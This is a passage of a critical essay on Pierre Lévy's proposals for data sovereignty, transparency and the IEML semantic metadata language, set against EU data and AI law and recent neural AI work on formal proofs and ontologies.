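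Following David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* (1998), Lévy rejects a world in which a hidden elite watches everyone else. He argues that transparency must be reciprocal, "without distinction" between rulers and ruled, and that people as well as data must be traceable. He tempers this with respect for citizens' private lives. He takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi the observation that sending information used to be expensive, whereas now limiting its spread costs money. His answer is to let individuals decide who receives their data.

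This answer is sensible, but it abandons the symmetry. A minister who can read a nurse's file can do more to the nurse than the nurse could do with the minister's file. Platform administrators are citizens too, and Lévy does not say which parts of their lives should stay private. It would be better to tie transparency to power, so that officials and companies must disclose how they make decisions while people keep their medical histories private. Whistle-blowers, whose leaks Lévy credits with making secrecy riskier for the powerful, also need to be hard to trace.

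Lévy does recognise another kind of limit, citing the philosopher of science Michael Polanyi, who argued that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit skill and experience that nobody can fully spell out. This counters the charge that Lévy's project promises total transparency, but it does not protect anyone's privacy.

### What European law provides

EU law gives people several of the things Lévy asks for, in limited forms. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to data portability, which lets them obtain the data they have provided to an organisation in a machine-readable format and take it elsewhere. The right applies only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, and it does not cover the conclusions the organisation has drawn about them. It would often not help the nurse, because a public university usually keeps its records under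 a public duty. She could still demand a copy under the separate right of access.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars, watches and tractors. Users, whether individuals or companies, can see what their machine records and have the manufacturer pass it to another firm, such as an independent repairer. This comes close to the control over "the data they produce" that Lévy describes. The Act also makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers, but it does not give them control over a social feed.

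Lévy's demand for plain descriptions of training data has a counterpart in the AI Act. Since August 2025, developers releasing general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the training content, with a deadline of August 2027 for models released earlier. Developers must use the official template to list the main data collections, and large developers must also list the top tenth of scraped web domains by volume. A newspaper may therefore learn that a developer used its site, but not whether a particular article was included. Lévy also wanted the training algorithms described, but those descriptions go into technical documentation that the public does not see.

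These rules may soon change. The European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" in November 2025. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it would amend the GDPR, the Data Act, the AI Act and the rules on cookies, and save businesses a promised five billion euros by 2029. The Commission also wanted to confirm that developers may rely on their own "legitimate interest", instead of people's consent, to train AI on personal data, although people would have a right to object.

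The EU member states agreed their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data and clarify the standards for pseudonymisation. This technique makes data harder to link to a person, according to The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The member states also want to make AI training simpler, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the position is not yet law.

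The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the text would maintain high standards of privacy. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reads it as weakening data protection and releasing personal data for AI training. The digital policy expert Robin Berjon had already criticised the Commission's version in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), finding a few real simplifications but more provisions that would defeat their own aims. Lévy predicted in 2019 that his principles would prevail more and more, barring "catastrophe or regression". In Europe, transparency about training data has advanced, but governments are trying to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

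### The memory of an AI assistant

AI assistants that remember past conversations are a hard case for data sovereignty. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) argues that an assistant becomes more valuable as it learns about its user, much as a social network does when more people join, so leaving it would feel like a "cognitive amputation". Brcic supports this with personal experience of preferring the assistant with the longest shared history, and leaves the measurement of switching costs to future work. The claim that value grows faster than memory is therefore a conjecture, but it is easy to see why users would hesitate to leave an assistant that remembers them.

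It is hard to say who produced such a memory, because the user supplied the conversations and the system inferred from them that the user is anxious about money or prefers short answers. An export of the conversations would omit these inferences, and even if they were included, another company's model might make little use of them. The conversations may also contain a friend's secrets. Brcic wants laws that make the whole memory portable and let users see what it contains, how it is used and how it has been edited. According to Brcic, the AI Act does not provide for users to inspect the memory in this way.

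In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition*, Lévy welcomes this memory as a means of self-examination. He lists surveillance among the obvious threats but thinks cultural dangers, such as endless repetition and herd thinking, may be graver. He doesn't say who should control the memory, though his 2019 principle would give control to the user.

### Education and responsibility for data

Lévy relies less on law than on education. He repeated in the 2025 interview that regulating AI is probably necessary but seems difficult, and added that users bear the main responsibility, "as with any technique". Placing the main responsibility on users is hard to reconcile with his own list of sources of AI bias, most of which developers control.

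In 2019 Lévy called education in critical thinking the only serious remedy for online manipulation. By 2023 he wanted pupils to work like small intelligence agencies, choosing varied sources, testing explicit hypotheses and cross-checking what they find. He had tried something similar at the University of Ottawa, where he recalls making students join Twitter, pick about six subjects and follow experts or supporters of opposing views on each. The students, sometimes more than two hundred in a class, took notes together on Twitter, and their grades depended on taking part online.

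The method is an inventive way to teach people to control what they read. But Lévy reports no comparison with a class taught differently, so its effect on critical thinking is unknown. It also fits poorly with data sovereignty, since students had to give data to a commercial platform to earn their grades.

His more original argument concerns the people who create data. In 2019 he complained that AI ethics usually stops at banning harmful uses and correcting bias, when it should also have positive aims. His *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the complaint and adds that even the smallest action in an application now feeds training data. His *AI is at the Heart of the New Communication Ecosystem* (2025) concludes that ethics must cover everything people do online. He says journalists, teachers and researchers have a greater duty than others because models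 give their words more weight. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, makes this point central to his own thinking on the subject.

In the same text, Lévy also questions the sources that developers might trust instead. He alleges that Hamas supporters have taken over several Wikipedia articles by exploiting the encyclopedia's rules, citing mostly news, opinion and advocacy pieces. He also says a BBC investigation found that AI assistants produce fake news in 45% of cases. This overstates the finding, which was that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, such as poor sourcing. Still, his concern about Wikipedia points to a real weakness in the 2023 principles, which presented Wikimedia as the model for a commons. An organised group can use a commons' openness to take control of it, and Lévy proposes no safeguard.

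Individual care also does little against automated propaganda. A teacher who checks every post cannot outweigh a network that publishes millions of articles a year, so developers have to filter what they collect. And Lévy asks people to take responsibility for data that they often cannot keep out of training. His argument would be stronger if he connected it to data sovereignty, because it is fairer to ask people to take more responsibility for a contribution when they have some control over it.

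Other essays from late 2025 and early 2026 put more weight on personal discipline. Lévy's *Humanism and artificial intelligence* (2025) asks scholars to keep reading, writing and thinking for themselves. It accepts using AI to explain a text, organise notes or improve a bibliography, but never to replace reading or any writing that isn't administrative. Because writing adds to a memory that trains AI and may reach future generations, Lévy exclaims, "What a responsibility!" *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (Lévy, 2026) repeats the essay's warning that models will mislead the ignorant, while the learned can master them. Lévy's *Collective Intelligence and AI* (2026) makes the case for education to secondary-school teachers. The humanism essay offers principles for how scholars should work, but does not address who should own their data, open the models or settle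 disputes over either.

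## Interoperable semantic metadata and communities that examine themselves

Even when people label their data carefully, others can use the labels only if they know what the labels mean. Lévy therefore wants semantic interoperability as well as openness, so that different systems can exchange data and relate the concepts in it.

Two databases can use the same file format but have no concepts in common. RDF, a Web standard, structures statements as a subject, a relation and an object, but lets the writer choose the relations and objects. In an October 2023 essay on the INTLEKT Metadata site, Lévy names three systems with different categories: Wikidata for encyclopaedic facts, schema.org for websites and CIDOC-CRM for museums. Wikidata links a painting directly to its painter, while CIDOC-CRM links the painting to the event of its production and that event to the painter. A program written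 for one will not find painters in the other until somebody writes a translation rule.

Lévy counts hundreds of such incompatible ontologies, or explicit lists of a field's concepts and the relations among them. "Incompatible" is a little strong, because people do create mappings between ontologies, but they have to do it pair by pair.

Tags cause more trouble because, as Lévy pointed out in 2019, people use many tags for one concept, tags vary by language, and one tag can have unrelated meanings. His example is #GPL, which may stand for the General Public License, a software licence, or for a "global player league". Readers also can't find out why somebody chose a tag. Librarians solved much of this with standard keywords, but each institution had its own, which mattered less when a catalogue covered one building.

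### A language from six primitives

Lévy's solution, IEML, starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that a word gets its meaning from its contrasts with other words, as "buy" does from "sell", "lend" and "rent". Spelling doesn't show these contrasts, since "buy" looks more like "bury" than like "sell". Lévy set out to construct a language in which differences in form match differences in meaning, so that a program could compare two concepts by comparing the expressions for them. The program would need only the grammar and the dictionary, not statistics from millions of texts. He gave IEML the syntax of a regular language, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can analyse.

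The six primitives are emptiness, the virtual (whatever is abstract or potential), the actual (whatever is concrete), sign, being (anyone or anything that interprets signs) and thing. Lévy combines them by a kind of multiplication in which order matters. INTLEKT Metadata's *Semantic Computing with IEML* (2022), the text of a keynote by Lévy, explains the nine concepts formed by pairing sign, being and thing. Combining each of these with commitment gives nine social roles, shown here in brackets.

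| First term | Paired with sign | Paired with being | Paired with thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Reflection (interpreter) | Language (storyteller) | Memory (scribe) |
| Being | Society (chief) | Emotion (parent) | World (judge) |
| Thing | Truth (researcher) | Life (healer) | Space (guardian) |

A program can determine from the form of the words alone that "storyteller" and "scribe" belong to the same table, share a first term and differ in the second. It cannot determine that scribes write, or why judges are paired with "world" rather than "truth". Lévy made those choices, and the program recovers the relations he put in. Those relations are still useful, just as map coordinates are useful even though somebody had to survey the ground first. But "computable semantics" covers less than the phrase suggests, since it deals with relations among concepts, which Lévy himself separates from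 truth and from the effects of speech on a social situation.

Lévy also says that IEML imposes no classification in advance. This is true of the theories people might write in it, but hardly true of its dictionary, where every word belongs to exactly one table and the tables rest on his six primitives. He replies that he collected these distinctions from old traditions rather than inventing them, but a community that classifies things differently would still have to build its concepts from his.

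The dictionary's size has varied. In December 2017 Lévy gave it 3,500 words, with a ceiling of 10,000. In 2020 he put the number of basic units at about 3,000 in one blog post and about 5,000 in another. In the 2022 keynote he counted 3,000 words in 120 tables and announced that the language was finished after more than twenty-five years of work. The figure was still 3,000 in January 2025.

Grammar has to supply everything else. In the 2019 version, a word names a theme, a sentence describes an event or a fact, and a super-sentence connects facts in a causal hypothesis, a theory or a story. A sentence has nine roles, including a root (usually the verb), time, place, intention and manner. An expression at any of the three levels can serve as a USL, the address of a concept. According to the keynote, Lévy's group had demonstrated the algebraic structure for words, but it was still a conjecture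 for sentences, the form in which users would have to build most of their concepts.

### One flood described twice

Suppose a river authority publishes water levels, rainfall and a list of damaged addresses at one URL. English-speaking hydrologists tag the dataset "flood", and a French residents' association tags it "inondation". A search for one tag misses material labelled only with the other. A bilingual dictionary only partly solves the problem, because "flood" can mean that a river has risen, which is "crue" in French, or that water has covered the land, which is "inondation".

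In IEML, each group would attach a USL to the same URL. The URL gives the location of the data, and the USL gives what a group takes the data to be about. Lévy does not want one official description, so both would be kept. A program could compute that both concepts involve water but differ in where the water is, and show each group the other's label in its own language. The glosses below put in plain language what the groups might write at each level, with the test that Lévy applies.

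| Level | Hydrologists | Residents | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Rise of a river | Water covering inhabited land | Relevance |
| Sentence | The river rose two metres on 3 March | Water entered forty homes on 3 March | Truth |
| Super-sentence | The town flooded because rain fell on frozen ground | The town flooded because builders had paved the meadows upstream | Elegance |

Lévy says that a label for a theme is never false, because it only records that somebody found the theme relevant, but a volunteer who tags the river data "opera" has made a mistake. As a safeguard, he says taggers should identify themselves and their procedure, which would at least help others find the mistake.

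Sentences are easier to judge because anyone can compare a claim such as "the river rose two metres" with the data, provided the authors name the gauge and the method. A program can then reason from the verified facts. For example, given the rule that every flooded home needs an electrical inspection, it can list the forty homes that need one.

Lévy holds that a theory is never true, because it is by definition a hypothesis. He would judge it by whether the data corroborate it, whether it contradicts itself, how few concepts it needs and how many facts it explains. "Elegance" is a poor name for these criteria, since the first is evidence. Whether rain or paving caused the damage also matters to the town, because the answer may decide who pays. Karl Popper, whom Lévy follows here, argued that nobody can prove a theory but that a test can refute one, so truth matters for theories too.

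The example also raises a problem that Lévy's grammar does not solve. He says IEML has no synonyms, because each distinct expression is a distinct concept. But two people might still express the same idea differently, just as librarians who share a thesaurus often index the same book differently. One hydrologist might write "rise of a river" and another "river leaving its bed", and the program would treat these as two concepts. It may compute that they are close, but somebody would have to test whether it does so reliably.

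Lévy concedes that IEML cannot settle which USL belongs to a URL. Attaching a USL is always an act of interpretation, though he would let an algorithm do it provided that anyone could inspect the algorithm. He also grants that people can lie in IEML, or ironically label as good what they think is bad, so a label can be wrong even if it has only one meaning. He says total transparency is impossible, partly because researchers always choose their categories for some purpose and seldom state it.

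### Rankings that a community can change

Lévy proposes the authority function as a remedy for Google's secret ranking of scholarship. It is an explicit rule by which a community ranks works, people or data. The community's members would choose which acts count, how much each counts, and whose acts and which datasets to include. They could also distinguish between citing a method to use it and citing it to reject it, which ordinary citation counts treat the same.

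Suppose, using invented figures, that article A has 40 citations and other researchers have reused its data twice, while article B has 10 citations and 12 reuses. Counting only citations puts A first. If each reuse counts as much as five citations, A scores 40 + (2 × 5) = 50 and B scores 10 + (12 × 5) = 70, so B comes first. The two articles tie when a reuse counts as much as three citations.

A single published ranking would show the community only who won. If members can see and change the weights, they learn that the order depends on whether a reuse is worth more than three citations, and they can argue about that. Hydrologists who spend years collecting measurements may well say it is. If the articles also carry USLs, members could apply the same rule to each topic and discover, say, that research on river levels gets nearly all the credit and research on evacuation almost none. They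 might then fund different work or change the rule, and check the results again. This is what Lévy means by reflexive collective intelligence, because the process shows the group how it thinks.

Article identifiers and a record of reuses would be enough to do the calculation for A and B, so a journal could try it now without IEML. IEML would help only with the comparison by topic, where it would compete with existing subject headings.

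Open rankings also create problems. Once authors know that a reuse counts for five citations, some will ask their friends to reuse their data. A hiring committee with one post to fill must choose one rule, and whoever sets the default weights will have much of the power that Lévy wants to spread. He includes reading among the acts that might count, and sees no particular technical difficulty because the platforms already measure people's engagement in detail. But measuring reading means recording what scholars read, which fits badly with his demand that people control their own data.

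### Who governs the dictionary?

In a 2020 post, Lévy says that semantic interoperability depends on everyone sharing elements "whose meanings are fixed". Somebody has to fix those meanings and decide what happens when usage changes. Since users build complex concepts out of simple ones, changing one entry could alter the meaning of every USL that contains it.

Another post on the same blog states that IEML "belongs to INTLEKT Metadata Inc." and is patented, but the number it gives is for a provisional application. The American patent office does not examine provisional applications, and they lapse after a year unless a full application follows. INTLEKT Metadata's website says that IEML is intended to become a standard and that the Canadian government funded the research for fourteen years through Lévy's university chair. So public money paid for much of a language that a private company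 has claimed to own.

The company has opened part of IEML. Écritures numériques' *Guest Seminar by Pierre Lévy on the IEML (Information Economy MetaLanguage) Project* (2022) lists an open-source program for analysing IEML, written by Louis van Beurden, and a discussion of how to turn the language into a collaborative open-source project. Open software lets anyone check how a program reads an expression, but it does not give users a say over the dictionary, and Lévy's presentations do not describe a procedure for changing an entry. Museums have a better arrangement for CIDOC-CRM, which a working group maintains in open meetings. By Lévy's own principles, a language for humanity's shared memory should be a commons with at least as much public control as CIDOC-CRM.

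There is little evidence that IEML is in use. In 2020 Lévy wrote that he had tested the language's expressive range in several fields of the humanities and earth sciences, with positive results, but he gave no measurements. The 2022 keynote includes part of a mental health ontology, in which one formula generates a whole table of perception problems for the different senses. He gave another keynote on IEML at the Knowledge Graph Conference in May 2024. In January 2026 the home page of INTLEKT Metadata still carried the question of what IEML would bring "if it was adopted".

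These examples show that Lévy and his collaborators can write IEML and that software can process it, but not that strangers would describe the same data in the same way or find it faster. An independent trial would be especially valuable because Lévy invented IEML and heads the company, which helped to fund his 2025 essay in *RED*.

### Neural AI since the parrots

In 2017 Lévy gave a reason for calling language systems parrots. All animals have nervous systems, he argued, but only humans have language and reflexive consciousness, so artificial neurons can simulate only animal cognition. A model of human thought would also need to calculate with symbols and their meanings, which he intended IEML to do. Lévy infers what neural networks can do from their resemblance to animal nervous systems, and overlooks the possibility that a network trained on language might learn to work with symbols.

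Lévy has since become more generous about AI, writing in a November 2025 piece on the INTLEKT site that its replies sometimes make more sense "than an ordinary human could articulate". But in the *RED* essay, he still held that neural models cannot organise a world or keep track of an object as it changes.

In October 2023 he had criticised both branches of AI. He wrote that neural models are unreliable stores of knowledge because they reflect common opinion, make all kinds of errors and produce results without justification. Symbolic models, such as ontologies, are reliable and explainable, but experts have to build them by hand, which is slow and expensive.

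Mathematics now offers a hard test of these complaints. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, completed the work in 24 days. The agents had to translate arguments written for human experts into a formal language in which every definition and step is explicit. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

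The parrot comparison does not fit these agents, because agents that only repeated the published arguments would have got stuck wherever those arguments were wrong. The agents also justified their results, since the checked proof is the justification. And they wrote a huge body of formal definitions and proofs in 24 days, although Lévy had described formal modelling as slow, costly and manual.

Studies of ontologies are more direct evidence, because a proof checker rejects an invalid step but no checker will reject an ontology of floods whose definition of "flood victim" omits tenants. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories about users' needs and lists of questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer, using ten ontologies and 100 questions in all. The best combination of model and prompt did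 significantly better than novice engineers, but the models made some recurring mistakes and the quality varied.

Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2024) studied matching, the task of finding which concepts in two ontologies correspond. Their system *Agent-OM*, built on language models, came close to the best existing systems on simple tasks and did significantly better on complex ones. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Experts still need to review the results, but they no longer have to write every definition and link by hand.

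Progress in matching ontologies weakens the case for a common language. If a model can relate Wikidata to CIDOC-CRM on request, the two communities may see little reason to learn a third system. Lévy still has a good argument, because a common language would make the results easier to check. A hundred ontologies form 4,950 pairs, and although a model could match them all, nobody would check every match. A common language would require only a hundred translations, and each community could check its own.

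### The hybrid proposal

Lévy proposes combining the two branches to address the weaknesses of each. His 2023 essay places three layers between the user and the data. In the first, a neural model translates between natural language and IEML. The second contains the IEML descriptions, which programs can use to reason and compare concepts. In the third, another neural model classifies data under IEML labels and generates new data from IEML prompts. The 2025 essay keeps this design and adds that ordinary users would not have to deal with IEML.

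A resident might type, in French, that the dataset is about the flood. The neural model proposes a USL, which the dictionary and grammar turn back into French as "rise of a river". The resident corrects this to "water covering inhabited land". The best argument for the hybrid is that people can read and correct a label far more easily than the numbers inside a neural network. The label also stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas a model's output for the same question may vary.

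Axiom Math's result supports the general idea of having neural models write and a symbolic system check their output. It does not support IEML in particular, because IEML's software can confirm that an expression is well formed but not that it fits the data. If the resident does not notice the mistake, the dataset will contain a label that is unambiguous but wrong.

Lévy also expects models to learn more efficiently, and to be easier to explain, if their basic units are IEML concepts instead of fragments of words, but he reports no experiment that tests this. Developers would first have to translate enormous quantities of text into IEML, presumably with a neural model, and that model's errors would enter the training data.

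Around 2021 Lévy wrote that adopting IEML would require only a concerted effort to train specialists to translate metadata into it. Neural models may now be able to do most of that translation. But a model good enough to translate "flood" correctly into IEML has already identified which kind of flood the speaker means, and it could record that meaning in plain French or in an existing ontology instead. Researchers could test whether IEML adds anything by having the same model describe the same datasets in IEML, in plain French and in an existing ontology, and then measuring how often strangers find the right data and how often residents notice a wrong label.
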